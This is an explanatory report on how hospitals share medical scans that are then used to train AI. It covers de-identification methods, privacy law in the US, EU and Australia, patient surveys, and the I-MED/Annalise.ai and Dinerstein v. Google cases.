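# Unauthorised AI training on shared medical images: the risks to hospitals and the ways to limit them

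## How medical images are shared and why hospitals fear their reuse

Clinicians use medical images to diagnose and treat disease. These include X-rays, CT and MRI scans, ultrasound, mammograms, photographs of skin and digitised slides of tissue. Hospitals keep the images for the patient's later care and share some with researchers, public archives and companies. Many of these recipients now want them to train artificial intelligence (AI) models that read scans. This training is a secondary use of patient data, meaning a use other than the care for which the hospital collected it. It is unauthorised when it breaks the law, a contract or a licence, or when it happens without the knowledge of the people concerned.

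Hospitals share this worry with imaging chains (companies that run many scanning clinics), biobanks (stores of donated tissue and related data), research archives and health insurers.

### What a scan holds and how it travels

Hospitals store a chest X-ray as a file in DICOM, the standard format for medical images. The file holds the picture, as a grid of brightness values (pixels), and a header, a long list of numbered fields about the patient, the scanner and the examination. *Deep classification algorithm for De-identification of DICOM medical images* (2025) lists the fields that need removing before the file is shared, including the patient's name, ID and birth date, the study date, and the names of the referring physician and the machine's operator. Hospitals usually keep the radiologist's report, a short text on what the picture shows, in a separate system under the same study number.

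*MIMIC-CXR* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes how 377,110 X-rays from 65,379 patients left the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to form the image collection of the same name. The X-ray machine often writes text straight into the pixels, such as which side is left, the time, and sometimes the patient's name and date of birth. Because the machine does this before it sends the file on, nobody can recover a version without the text later. The file then goes to the hospital's picture archiving and communication system (PACS), where a radiologist opens it, compares it with earlier images and dictates the report to speech-recognition software.

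Most scans go no further than the archive. To build the MIMIC-CXR dataset, researchers copied images out of the archive and gave each patient a random eight-digit number. They shifted all of a patient's dates by the same amount, into the years 2100 to 2200, which preserved the intervals between scans but not the season or the day of the week. Software blacked out any text in the images that resembled a name or a date, and other software replaced identifying words in the reports with underscores.

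The team then checked the result by hand. Two people looked at each of 6,900 images and found no identifying text. In 2,238 reports, the software had missed 8 of 9,778 identifying words, and the team deleted those eight. The collection has 227,835 reports, so if the sample was typical, the unchecked ones still contain about 800 missed words. Six of the eight were clinicians' names or initials and the other two were dates, so the risk to patients is small but not zero.

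Outside users find the files on PhysioNet, a website for sharing medical research data. They register, complete a course on research with human subjects and sign a data use agreement, a contract that sets out how the recipient may use a dataset. This agreement forbids them to share the images or try to identify anyone. They then download the images to their own computers, where the hospital can no longer see what happens to the files.

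### What training does, and why labelled scans are scarce

To train a model, developers collect images and label each with the answer they want the model to learn, such as "collapsed lung" or "no finding". The model is a program with adjustable numbers, often millions of them. It produces a guess for each image. The training software measures how far the guess is from the label and adjusts every number slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times for every image. The developers then test the model on patients whose scans were not used in training. The finished model consists of these numbers and contains no image files, but it can store particular examples closely enough that someone can recover or recognise them, which researchers call memorisation.

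Hospitals have plenty of images, but reliable labels are scarcer because they need a specialist's time. *Copycats* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2024) attributes the small size of older medical datasets, often tens or hundreds of patients, to privacy concerns and the high cost of expert annotation. Makers of the larger recent datasets saved money by using software to extract labels from radiologists' reports, but those labels are less accurate. A hospital archive offers a developer years of scans, each with an expert's reading already attached, at no extra cost. The commercial demand is clear. *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* (McGhee, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) counted 1,012 AI products that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared, 777 of them for radiology.

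### Pseudonymised, de-identified, anonymous

Before an image leaves the hospital, someone normally removes the patient's identity from it. Clunie, Flanders and colleagues (2023), in *Report of the Medical Image De-Identification (MIDI) Task Group*, found that standards, publications and laws contradict one another on the terms for this process. In *pseudonymised* data, codes replace names, but someone can still link the codes to the patients. *De-identification* goes further by removing or altering details until nobody can reasonably identify the patient from the data. Data are *anonymous*, in the European legal sense, when nobody, including the hospital, can tie them to a person by any means reasonably likely to be used.

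Names and record numbers are direct identifiers. Age, sex and place are indirect identifiers, which identify a person only when combined with something an outsider already knows. The DICOM standard prescribes an action for each risky header field. *Medical Image De-Identification Resources* (2025) reproduces the options, which are to remove the field, empty it, fill it with a dummy value, clean it, or keep it. The example below shows what these actions might do to the record of an invented patient, Anna Berg.

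| | Hospital archive | Pseudonymised | De-identified | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Anna Berg, no. 4471902 | Code K-208; the hospital keeps the key | Random number; the recipient gets no key | No number, and no key exists |
| Birth or age | 12 March 1961 | 1961 | 63 | 60–69 |
| Date of scan | 3 February 2025 | 3 February 2025 | 19 June 2148 (shifted) | None |
| Text in the picture | "BERG A 12/03/61" | Blacked out | Blacked out | Blacked out |
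| Report | "Mrs Berg's heart is larger than on 10 January" | "The patient's heart is larger than on 10 January" | "\_\_\_ heart is larger than on \_\_\_" | "Enlarged heart: yes" |

The record becomes less useful from left to right. The last column also describes an aim that may not be fully met, because the picture of Berg's chest is the same in all four columns, and researchers have matched nameless chest X-rays to other images of the same person. Clunie and colleagues consider it impractical, if not impossible, to reduce the risk of re-identification (working out whom a nameless record belongs to) to zero.

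HIPAA, the US health privacy law, lets a hospital de-identify scans by removing a fixed list of identifiers, from telephone numbers to full-face photographs. Once they are removed, the law's protections no longer apply, according to TechTarget's *De-Identification of PHI According to the HIPAA Privacy Rule* (PHI is protected health information). HIPAA then allows the hospital to give the scans to a company without asking anyone.

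The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, exempts anonymous data and has generally treated pseudonymised data as personal. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) qualified this in September 2025. The CJEU's *Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025) recounts the case, which concerned an EU agency's dealings with the former shareholders and creditors of a collapsed Spanish bank. Jones Day's *CJEU clarifies scope of personal data in EDPS v SRB decision* (2025) explains that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for the recipient, and that the duty to inform people applies when the organisation collects the data. By that reasoning, the GDPR might not apply to scans held by a company that cannot link the codes to patients, but the hospital would still have had to tell its patients that the company might receive them.

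### Three meanings of "unauthorised", and five routes to a model

Training can be unlawful, for example when a European clinic, without legal grounds, gives a company scans with patients' names on them. A regulator or a court can then intervene.

Unauthorised reuse can also breach a contract or licence, even where no privacy law applies. A researcher who signs the MIMIC-CXR agreement and passes the images to a start-up has breached it, whether or not any patient is identifiable. Some users take the terms very seriously. *Designing a computer-assisted diagnosis system for cardiomegaly detection and radiology report generation* prints similar images from another collection in place of the MIMIC-CXR ones. Licences on freely downloadable sets are also binding. The licence for HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion photographs, bars commercial use. Patients are usually not parties to these agreements,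 so the archive or the hospital has to enforce them.

Training can also be lawful without the patient knowing about it. The Boston hospital's ethics board waived individual consent for MIMIC-CXR because the project did not affect care and the team had removed protected health information. The UK's Human Tissue Act 2004 allows researchers to use leftover tissue without explicit consent if they cannot tell whose it is. The Australian imaging chain I-MED shared scans with the AI company Annalise.ai without its patients' knowledge. In such cases, a patient who objects may have nobody to sue, and bad publicity may be the only penalty.

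Images reach a model by five routes:

- A deal: a hospital or chain supplies scans to a developer under contract, for money, for a share in the product or for early use of it.
- A public dataset: researchers post a collection for other researchers, and a developer downloads it, sometimes from a copy that has lost its licence on the way.
- Web scraping: programs that gather pictures from open websites in bulk pick up medical ones along with everything else.
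- An upload: a doctor, a secretary or a patient puts a scan into an AI tool to get an answer, and the tool's provider keeps it.
- A software vendor: a supplier that stores or analyses a hospital's scans as a service also uses them to improve its product, under a clause that few at the hospital have read or under none.

### What hospitals stand to lose

Most hospitals' main concern is keeping patients' trust, since patients agree to be examined and share their histories on the understanding that the information serves their care. An imaging chain can lose customers to a nearby competitor. A biobank depends on donors who gave tissue on stated terms, and a research archive depends on hospitals that will stop contributing if images leak.

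Legal liability and blame tend to stay with the body that collected the data, even when the misuse happens elsewhere. The means of preventing harm are not passed on with the files. Clunie and colleagues observe that publicly released data are difficult to retract and that any harm may be hard to measure or compensate. They also assume that data use agreements will not stop a determined adversary once the files are openly available.

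Hospitals also risk losing money, because a hospital that sells access to its archive has less to sell if a competitor's model has already learned from a stray copy. Some members of the public also think that hospitals get the worse of such deals. "They make mincemeat of you if you're not careful", a participant said of companies' contracts in *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research* (Kuo, O'Hanlon and colleagues, 2026). In *Anticipating Moral and Economic Considerations, Opportunities, and Potential Frictions for AI* (Schilder, Keyser and colleagues, 2026), 17 people in the Netherlands, including radiologists, company staff and patient representatives, imagined radiology with AI in 2040. Its economic benefits and drawbacks were one of the seven main themes of their discussion.

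The hardest loss to repair comes after training. A conscientious partner will delete a hospital's files on request, but this doesn't change a model already trained on them. Each image has adjusted the same numbers in the model as all the others, so the only sure way to remove one patient's influence is to train again without that patient's scans. The developer may already have sold the model to hundreds of clinics. Privacy work therefore has to cover more than the file header. The Radiological Society of North America's *Medical Imaging AI Opens a Pandora's Box of Privacy-Related Risks* makes the same point, reporting that generative models can produce images very close to real patients' scans.

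### What patients think of commercial use

Surveys in several countries show that people's acceptance of reuse depends heavily on who receives the images. Ongena, Kwee and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective Radiology Research*, asked 2,409 Dutch adults who may reuse anonymised data from a diagnostic scan. Only 2.6% would never allow a hospital to reuse the data, while 63.5% would never allow a commercial firm to. Another 34.2% would allow a firm to reuse it if the patient explicitly agreed.

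The researchers timed how long each respondent spent on the explanation, which stated that the data was anonymous. The 770 who took long enough to read it were more relaxed about hospitals: 41.0% thought consent unnecessary, against 31.4% of the whole sample. They were no more relaxed about companies (66.0% said never), so the objection to commercial use does not look like a misunderstanding that a clearer explanation would resolve.

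British respondents were more supportive. Lewis, Groarke and colleagues (2025), in *Public Awareness of and Attitudes Toward the Use of AI in Pathology*, surveyed 1,518 UK adults, of whom 87% supported the use of de-identified images of their tissue by public bodies such as universities, and 63% by private research companies. The question probably explains part of the difference from the Dutch result, since this survey was about diagnosing and managing cancer and the Dutch one named no disease. Only 51% trusted companies to use the images for nothing else, so at least one respondent in nine supported sharing with companies without having that trust.

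People also care about being asked for consent, perhaps more than about being anonymous. Chandrasekaran, Takale and Moustakas (2025), in *Listening to Patients' Voices on the Use of AI in Health Care*, analysed the answers of 6,904 Canadians. With informed consent, 64.7% were comfortable with scientists using their health data for AI research, compared with 47.4% if the data were de-identified but used without consent.

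People waiting for a scan seem fairly willing to let their images be used for AI research, at least where no company is involved. In McGhee and colleagues' survey of 226 CT and MRI outpatients in Alabama, about 57% agreed that an academic centre should use their images for this purpose, while 11% disagreed. In London, Maclean, Aniq and colleagues (2026) found in *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology* that 64% of 162 imaging outpatients wanted AI in health care, though 43% thought it would make their confidential data less safe and only 15% thought it would make the data safer.

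This goodwill may shrink when patients are told more. *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care* examined software that takes notes during consultations. Given basic information, 84 patients (81.6%) agreed to the tool, but 57 (55.3%) agreed when the description also covered its AI features, data storage and the involvement of companies. The results don't show which of the added facts put people off, and they are only a hint about imaging because the study concerned a different use of AI.

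Discussion groups help to explain the numbers. Kuo and colleagues held eight groups with 41 members of the British public. Participants were most comfortable with a university cancer study of limited scope and least comfortable with a case that involved a child's data, transfer abroad and a company. They distrusted companies but accepted them if patients benefited. One participant had noticed that data generated from the original data "may continue to exist". Karger (2026) interviewed 34 German patients in groups for *Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics*, and some feared misuse by employers, insurers or companies. Yet *Health data sharing in Germany* reports that about 57% of respondents would share health data for research with health insurers, more than with public research institutions (43%), and that 66% would refuse to share it with technology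 companies.

In *Perceptions and Willingness of Patients and Caregivers*, however, 74.8% of 400 respondents supported commercial use of health data that patients generate themselves. Such data differ from hospital scans, but the result suggests that people are not always hostile to companies. All these figures come from answers to hypothetical questions, which may not reliably predict what people would do at a reception desk.

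### What it costs to keep scans back

Refusing to share any images would also harm patients. Johnson and colleagues point to backlogs in reading scans that have reduced the quality of care in Britain's National Health Service and the US veterans' health system. They also cite countries with very few radiologists, such as Rwanda, which had 11 for 12 million people in 2015. Software that reads chest X-rays reliably would be very useful in these places.

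Such software needs scans from many places. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues explain that if the sicker patients in a training set all come from one cancer clinic, the model may learn to recognise traces of that clinic's scanner and report disease whenever it finds them. It will then score well in testing but fail elsewhere. Developers can catch this error only if the files still record where each scan came from, and they can check for worse results in women or older people only if the files still include sex and age. Removing too many details to protect privacy can therefore make a model less safe for patients.

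Asking every patient for consent also has drawbacks. Ongena and colleagues point out that some patients have died, some are gravely ill, and a large study may involve more people than anyone can contact. Refusals are also more common in some groups. In the British survey, respondents of Asian ethnicity had 59% lower odds of supporting the development of these tools than white respondents, after adjustment for other factors. This estimate is rough because it rests on 102 people. But a dataset limited to patients who consent would probably contain too few scans from such groups, and a model trained on it could well serve them worst.

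## I-MED and Annalise.ai: scans shared without patients' knowledge

I-MED Radiology Network is Australia's largest imaging chain, with 250 clinics that carry out more than 6 million procedures a year. Between 2020 and 2022 it gave millions of scans to an AI company it had helped set up, without telling patients or asking for their consent. The national privacy regulator looked into the deal and took no action. Its published reasons are the clearest account so far of how a company can share scans this way under Australian law.

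### The joint venture and the press reports

I-MED's partner was Harrison.ai, which the doctor Aengus Tran and his brother Dimitry founded in 2018. Its first product helped fertility clinics choose embryos. The news site Crikey traced the partnership in *Patients' Scan Data Used to Train AI Without Their Knowledge* (2024). In 2019 the two companies announced a joint venture, Annalise.ai, to build software that reads scans. Aengus Tran said the deal gave Harrison.ai access to "one of the largest and most diverse medical imaging datasets globally". In its press release, I-MED promised to train the software on "millions of labelled anonymised imaging data". The plan was therefore public, but few patients would have read the press release before having a scan.

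The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the privacy regulator, later found that I-MED had shared fewer than 30 million studies and a similar number of radiologists' reports between April 2020 and January 2022. Each study covered one patient's complete imaging session, and the studies included X-rays, CT scans and ultrasounds. The OAIC did not publish an exact total, but if the number of studies was close to 30 million, I-MED shared about five years' worth of its work.

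Annalise.ai's first product, a tool for reading chest X-rays, needed only a small part of this. A 2021 paper funded by Annalise.ai lists 821,681 training images from 520,014 cases. I-MED's share came from "hundreds of imaging clinics" and dated from 2004 to 2019. The rest came from other collections. The company trained a second tool, for brain CT, on more than 200,000 scans from a "private radiology group in Australia". The paper on that tool does not name the group, but two of the paper's authors worked for I-MED.

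The X-ray tool seems to be useful. In the 2021 study, radiologists who used it were as good as or better than unaided ones at spotting 124 kinds of finding. I-MED then had 11 of its own radiologists try it for six weeks. According to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Australia deploys AI in radiology across the country* (2024), they said they changed 3.1% of their reports because of it, when I-MED had thought 1% would justify giving it to all 400 of its radiologists. This changed the care of 1.4% of patients, compared with an expected 0.5%. These figures come from a company with an interest in the product, and they do not show how many of the changes were correct. By 2024, regulators in more than 40 countries had approved the tool, and Harrison.ai, which had absorbed Annalise.ai, said that one in three Australian radiologists could use it.

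Crikey published Cam Wilson's investigation on 19 September 2024. Wilson had found no public evidence that patients had agreed. I-MED's privacy statement mentioned sharing data with "research bodies as authorised by Australian law", but not AI training. Neither company answered repeated requests for comment. The OAIC opened preliminary inquiries on 20 September, to gather information before deciding whether to investigate, according to Information Age's *Patient data used to train Aussie startup's AI*. The OAIC questioned I-MED, Harrison.ai and Annalise.ai until April 2025, and the Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, closed the matter on 31 July 2025.

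### What I-MED took out of the files

The OAIC's report lists six steps that I-MED took before it sent anything to Annalise.ai:

1. It separated the patient data from the dataset they came from. The two companies' computer systems also stayed separate.
2. It ran text-recognition software over the records. Such software can find words that form part of a picture as well as typed ones.
3. It used two hashing techniques to scramble unique identifiers, such as patient ID numbers, and names, addresses and phone numbers.
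4. It moved each date to a random one within a set number of years.
5. It grouped certain details into large bands so that unusual patients did not stand out. A patient aged 103, for example, might appear only as "90 or over".
6. It blacked out any text inside the image or within 10% of its border.

A hash function turns any input, such as a name, into a string of characters that looks random. The same input always gives the same string, so a developer can see that two scans belong to one patient without learning who that is. Nobody can run the function backwards, but an outsider can sometimes find the input by hashing guesses until one matches. An Australian mobile number has only 100 million possible values, and a laptop can hash all of them within minutes. The usual defence is to mix a secret value into every input before hashing it. The OAIC did not publish which two techniques I-MED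 used, so outsiders can't judge how strong the hashing was.

I-MED also barred Annalise.ai by contract from doing anything that would make patients reasonably identifiable, and from disclosing or publishing the data for any purpose. Annalise.ai had to keep the data in a secure environment and tell I-MED about any personal information it received by mistake.

Annalise.ai reported what the OAIC calls a "very small number" of instances in which de-identification had failed and it had received personal information. There were apparently two, since the OAIC later writes "in both cases". The companies then deleted or de-identified the material, and Kind considered the incidents minor. OAIC staff also looked at samples of the scans and other data and found nothing that identified a patient.

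These checks were fairly light. I-MED and Annalise.ai supplied the samples, and the OAIC said in its closing statement that it had not compelled anyone to produce documents. The only known failures are those that Annalise.ai noticed. If I-MED's software missed identifying words as often as the software used for MIMIC-CXR did, about 3,600 of those words would remain in every million reports. It may have done better, but the OAIC's report describes no hand count like the one in Boston.

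### Why I-MED did not have to ask

Three of the Australian Privacy Principles (APPs) in the Privacy Act 1988 were at issue. CAIDE's *Patient Data and Training AI* (2025), notes for a University of Melbourne seminar, lists them as open and transparent management of personal information (APP 1), notifying people when collecting it (APP 5), and its use or disclosure (APP 6).

Australian Privacy Principle (APP) 6 would have been the hardest for I-MED to satisfy. It allows an organisation to use personal information for the purpose it was collected for. Any other use needs consent or an exception, and the exception for related purposes covers health information only if the new purpose is directly related to the original one. It would be difficult to argue that building a commercial product is directly related to finding out whether a particular patient has pneumonia.

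I-MED argued instead that the principles did not apply, because they cover only personal information, meaning information about someone who is identified or "reasonably identifiable". The Act gives health information extra protection only if it is personal information, so it does not protect even an intimate scan once the scan can no longer reasonably be tied to anyone.

The outcome therefore depended on what "reasonably identifiable" means. The OAIC treats this as an objective test of what is practical in the circumstances, taking into account the cost, difficulty and likelihood of identifying someone. Information is generally not personal if identifying the patient is technically possible but so impractical that there is almost no likelihood of it happening. Kind accepted that I-MED's steps had not removed the risk entirely, but concluded that they had made it low enough that the scans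 were not personal information. I-MED therefore had no duty under the Act to notify patients or ask for their consent.

The contract mattered as much as the de-identification software. An OAIC spokesperson told the consumer organisation CHOICE, for its article *AI is increasingly invading our medical privacy*, that data de-identified under strict controls, as in this case, may not be de-identified in other contexts, such as a public release. The same file could therefore fall outside the Act on Annalise.ai's servers but within it on a public website. This legal test is more realistic than a fixed list of fields to delete, but it leaves patients relying on a contract that they have never seen and probably cannot enforce.

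The result might have been different in Europe. I-MED still held the original names and numbers, so it could presumably have repeated the hashing and matched the records to patients. For I-MED, the files would then have been only pseudonymised, and under the EU court's 2025 ruling it might have had to tell its patients about Annalise.ai.

Kind presented the case as an example of good privacy planning. But the OAIC warned that its report was not an endorsement of I-MED's practices and that it could still open an investigation. The praise has probably had more influence than the warning. The law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth soon drew lessons from the report for businesses that want to use de-identified data.

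### Reactions, and what changed afterwards

Nicole Archer, who had a chest X-ray at I-MED in the mid-2010s, told Crikey that it was "discombobulating" to learn how the company might have used it. Archer would probably have agreed if asked, because of the possible benefits and the family's experience of cancer, but now trusted companies less and was reconsidering whether to use I-MED again. I-MED may therefore have lost a customer by not asking. Carter and Prictor (2024), in *An imaging company gave its patients’ X-rays and CT scans*, write that other patients were reportedly avoiding the chain too. They also mention a data breach at I-MED involving records that went back to 2006, which may have added to the anger.

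The story embarrassed the government, whose industry minister, Ed Husic, had named Harrison.ai earlier that month as an example of AI that "doesn't necessarily pose a risk". InnovationAus' *Privacy regulator clears I-MED over consent-free sharing with AI startup* reports that the attorney-general, Mark Dreyfus, and the Greens party raised concerns.

Officials briefed the health minister, Mark Butler, in November 2024. The Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medical devices, released the briefing in August 2026 as *Unauthorised Use of Patient Information to Train Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The officials said that Australian device law does not regulate how developers source or share data, because lawmakers regard this as a matter for clinical practice and privacy law. The X-ray tool had been on the register of approved products since September 2020, and the officials saw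 no compliance problem with its supply. Consent was therefore a question for privacy law, and the OAIC later found that the Act did not cover the scans.

I-MED welcomed the OAIC's decision. In *Update on recent reports regarding Harrison.ai* (2025), it said it had followed frameworks from the OAIC and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and would keep its practices in line with "evolving legal, governance and community expectations".

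By then I-MED had apparently started asking for permission. Domino's forum post *I-MED now asking to use patients' scans to train AI* reproduces a Crikey headline from June 2025. A month later, InnovationAus reported that I-MED had begun asking "providers" (probably a slip for "patients") for permission to train AI on their scans, and that another chain, PRP Diagnostic Imaging, did the same.

It is unclear how much choice patients now have. I-MED's privacy policy, *Your privacy*, in force since December 2025, tells patients that the company may de-identify their information for "data projects" listed on its website. The policy describes no way to opt in or out. Patients can ask I-MED to anonymise their records after a scan, but I-MED and the referring doctor can then no longer link the images to the patient's medical record, which is a serious drawback for patients who object only to AI training.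 I-MED may be asking for permission separately, on a form at the clinic.

Patients can at least find out more than before. The list of projects, *How We Use Technology to Improve Patient Care*, names Annalise.ai, which still receives de-identified data, and Solventum, which uses de-identified data from radiologists' dictation to improve I-MED's speech-recognition tool. The list also covers tools that I-MED built itself, including one trained on past dictation recordings.

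No formal investigation or court case over the shared scans seems to have followed. The web address of Crikey's June 2025 story contains the words "class action lawsuit", so someone may have been considering one. The cover note to the briefing released in August 2026 still gives the outcome as the OAIC closing its inquiries.

The law has changed only a little. Since June 2025, the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024 has given Australians a right to sue over serious invasions of privacy. That right does not cover scans shared between 2020 and 2022, and the amendment did not alter the definition of personal information on which the I-MED decision rested. In 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, proposed loosening the rules by exempting some businesses from informed consent requirements if they undertook to act in people's best interests. CHOICE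 reports that Kind opposed weakening the rules.

### Should patients have been asked?

The OAIC's reasoning rests on the idea that privacy law exists to stop others from learning things about an identifiable person. On this view, if nobody can practically tell whose chest a scan shows, the patient has lost nothing that the law protects, and other patients may get better diagnoses. The usual practical obstacles to asking patients for consent also applied, since some of I-MED's scans were already 16 years old when the sharing began.

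Some critics doubt that the scans were anonymous. Vanessa Teague, a cryptographer at the Australian National University, has shown that supposedly anonymous Medicare records can identify people. She told Crikey that a chest X-ray combined with age and sex might narrow the possibilities to a small group, so the data were identifiable "at least for some people and possibly for many people". The OAIC published I-MED's six steps ten months later. Grouping unusual values deals with part of the problem, but someone with another X-ray of the same person may still be able to match the image. Under the Australian test, however, this matters only if someone is likely to try. Annalise.ai had little reason to try, and its contract forbade it. Teague's objection would be much stronger if the files had leaked.

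Other critics would object even if de-identification were perfect. Bruce Baer Arnold, a privacy expert, told Crikey that training AI on patients' data without their knowledge was "ethically tacky" even with sound legal grounds. In Arnold's view, doctors are custodians of scans but have long treated them as their own property. Arnold also criticised companies that reserve the right to share data with "our partners" without naming them. I-MED's list of projects now partly addresses this complaint, but not the lack of consent. Enrico Coiera, who directs the Centre for Health Informatics at Macquarie University, told CHOICE that patients should be asked before anyone uses their data to build AI, especially if there is a risk of identification. Coiera would personally agree to the use of de-identified data, but only for non-commercial research.

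Surveys suggest that many people share this view. Most respondents to the Dutch survey rejected commercial reuse even of anonymous scans, and in an Australian consumer survey that CHOICE cites, 83% thought companies should need people's approval before using their personal data to train AI. Better de-identification would not satisfy these people, because they object to who uses the scans and for what. The Privacy Act does not cover that objection once the data are no longer personal.

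Asking for permission is hardest for old scans. Patients who come in for a new scan already fill in forms, and I-MED and PRP have apparently found it feasible to ask them. Asking may also increase patients' trust. In a survey of 1,316 American adults about the use of clinical images in research and teaching, 56.3% said that being asked for permission would increase their trust and 40.5% said that it would make no difference (Medical Xpress, 2024). Health Imaging's *Radiologists assert new data consent agreements are needed* describes a group of American radiologists who want to go further and adopt a new, patient-centred approach to consent.

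The Productivity Commission argues that consent has become a formality because nobody has time to read what they agree to. Australia's competition regulator estimated that reading every privacy policy the average person encounters in a month would take 46 hours. This is a good argument against burying permission in a policy, but not against asking patients one plain question about commercial AI. A more serious problem is the risk that refusals will leave some groups underrepresented in the training data. Telling all patients and letting them opt out would probably lose fewer scans than asking them to opt in, but it would also include patients who never noticed they could opt out.

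Larson, Magnus and colleagues defend the use of scans without consent on different grounds in *Ethics of Using and Sharing Clinical Imaging Data for Artificial Intelligence* (*Radiology*, 2020). They argue that once a scan has served the patient's care, it should be treated as a public good to benefit future patients, and that everyone who uses the health system has some duty to help improve it. On this view, nobody owns the data in the ordinary sense. Hospitals and companies are stewards who must protect patients' privacy and also make the data widely available. They need not obtain consent where doing so would be prohibitively costly or burdensome, provided that strict ethical safeguards apply.

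This would justify I-MED's failure to trace everyone it had scanned since 2004. But the paper also calls it unethical for health providers to sell access to clinical data for more than their costs, whether they are paid in money or in kind, and especially under exclusive arrangements. I-MED had a stake in the joint venture. Crikey reported in 2024 that I-MED's private equity owners hoped to sell the chain for as much as $3 billion, a price that rested partly on that stake and on the chain's image archive. Harrison.ai promoted its access to the data as an advantage over its competitors.

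It is not publicly known whether I-MED offered the same scans to other developers. The contract barred Annalise.ai from passing them on, which helped protect patients but also meant that other developers, who might have built a better or cheaper tool, could not get the scans from Annalise.ai. I-MED could have reduced this conflict by letting several vetted developers work on the scans inside a system it controlled.

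## Google and two hospitals: patients who went to court

In 2019 Matt Dinerstein, a former patient of the University of Chicago Medical Center, sued the university and Google over records that Google had used to train predictive models. In London, Andrew Prismall sued Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind on behalf of about 1.6 million patients of the Royal Free hospitals. Judges dismissed both cases before trial.

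Both cases concerned health records, not image collections, and the London records were used for a kidney-alert app, not to train a model. But hospitals share scans under the same privacy laws and similar kinds of contract, and both cases show how little a patient can do after a hospital has shared their records.

### What Chicago sent to Google

The university and Google wanted software that could predict patients' future medical events, such as a return to hospital soon after discharge, and they signed a data use agreement in December 2016. The university then sent Google the electronic records of every adult it had treated between January 2010 and June 2016, according to *Dinerstein v. Google* (2020), the ruling of the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. The records covered diagnoses, procedures, medications, laboratory values and vital signs.

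The university agreed to remove direct identifiers such as names but left in the dates of service and doctors' and nurses' free-text notes. The University of California, San Francisco, supplied records for the same study without service dates or free-text notes, so a hospital could evidently take part without sharing them.

The dates mattered because Google was receiving them. Dinerstein had two short stays in the hospital in June 2015, carrying a phone with Google apps that recorded its location. Google could in theory have compared the phone's movements with the admission times in the records and identified his. Dinerstein did not allege that Google had done this.

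The agreement let Google use the records only to identify key medical information, develop predictive models and assess how well they worked. It also barred Google from disclosing information from the records or using them "to identify any individual", according to *Matt Dinerstein v. Google, LLC* (2023), a ruling by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois. The university could require Google to return or destroy the records.

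In return, the university received a perpetual, non-exclusive licence to use the trained models and their predictions for "internal non-commercial research purposes". The contract defined a trained model as its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The licence allowed the university to study the models but apparently not to sell them, and it is doubtful whether the university could use them in routine care. Google, meanwhile, had applied for a patent on a system that pools health records and predicts medical events.

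### Why the district court dismissed the claims

At each admission, Dinerstein received a privacy notice and signed a form. The form said the hospital could share medical information for approved research, and that the patient would receive no payment if the research proved valuable. It also said the hospital would obey the law and make "all efforts" to protect privacy. In the notice, the hospital promised to ask for written permission before selling a patient's information.

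Dinerstein's main claim was that the university had broken these promises. Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer dismissed the case but accepted part of this argument. She found "all efforts" too vague to enforce, and thought the transfer appeared to meet HIPAA's conditions for sharing records for research. But HIPAA also bans the sale of identifiable records without the patient's written permission. The records still had their dates, which HIPAA treats as identifying unless an expert has found the risk of identifying patients to be very small, and Dinerstein alleged that no expert had properly done so. The licence appeared to count as payment, because HIPAA's definition of a sale includes indirect and in-kind payment. Pallmeyer therefore held that Dinerstein had plausibly alleged an unauthorised sale.

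The claim failed because Dinerstein could not show a financial loss. Dinerstein argued that part of the hospital bill had paid for privacy, but could not say how much. Pallmeyer also rejected the alternative claim to a royalty for the use of the records, because royalties normally compensate property owners and Dinerstein had shown no property right in the data.

The other claims fared worse:

- Consumer fraud also required a financial loss.
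- The claim that Google had induced the university to break its contract needed evidence of intent, and the university had assured Google in writing that it was entitled to share the records.
- The privacy claim relied on a legal wrong called intrusion upon seclusion, which covers prying such as wiretapping or looking through someone's windows. Dinerstein recast it as a breach of medical confidentiality. Courts in Vermont and Connecticut allow patients to sue for that, but Illinois courts had not, and Pallmeyer declined to be the first.
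- The claims of implied contract and unjust enrichment fell with the rest.

### Why the appeals court went further

In July 2023 the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal on the more basic ground that Dinerstein had not suffered a concrete injury, which US federal courts require of anyone who sues.

The judges looked for a traditional kind of privacy lawsuit that resembled this one and found none in which the information had been anonymous. They considered the risk that Google would identify patients later too speculative, since Google had promised not to and Dinerstein did not allege that it intended to. In their earlier cases on stolen credit-card numbers, by contrast, the thieves obviously intended to use the numbers. A broken promise was not enough either if it had caused no actual harm, though the judges acknowledged that another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, had ruled otherwise.

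The reasoning is consistent, but it puts patients in a difficult position. Only Google could know whether anyone had matched the records to other data, yet a patient would need some evidence of this before a court would order Google to disclose anything. The ruling also relies heavily on a contract that patients had not signed, as the Australian regulator did in the I-MED case. It describes the records as anonymous, although the district court thought the dates in them could bring them under HIPAA's protection.

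The Seventh Circuit did not decide whether the university had sold the records, so Pallmeyer's analysis is not binding precedent, but hospitals would be unwise to ignore it. The court also did not decide whether Illinois should recognise a claim for breach of medical confidentiality. The judges noted that novel claims of this kind belong in state courts, which do not have to follow the federal rule on injury.

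### What HIPAA means for scans

HIPAA allows two ways to de-identify data. One is to remove 18 listed identifiers, including every date more precise than the year, so an X-ray labelled 3 February 2025 does not qualify even without the patient's name. The other is for a qualified expert to apply statistical methods and document that the risk of identification is very small.

The expert has to consider what the expected recipient could do by combining the records with other information reasonably available to it. The same scans might therefore pass if they went to a small software company but fail if they went to a company that tracks millions of phones. The fixed list is the same whoever receives the scans.

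HIPAA also allows hospitals to share a partly de-identified set of records, called a limited data set, for research under a data use agreement. Chicago used a limited data set. The hospital may keep dates, towns and postcodes but must remove names, record numbers, device serial numbers and full-face photographs, among other things. This suits imaging projects that follow a disease over time, because the scans keep their true dates. The hospital still has to clean the file headers, which often include the scanner's serial number.

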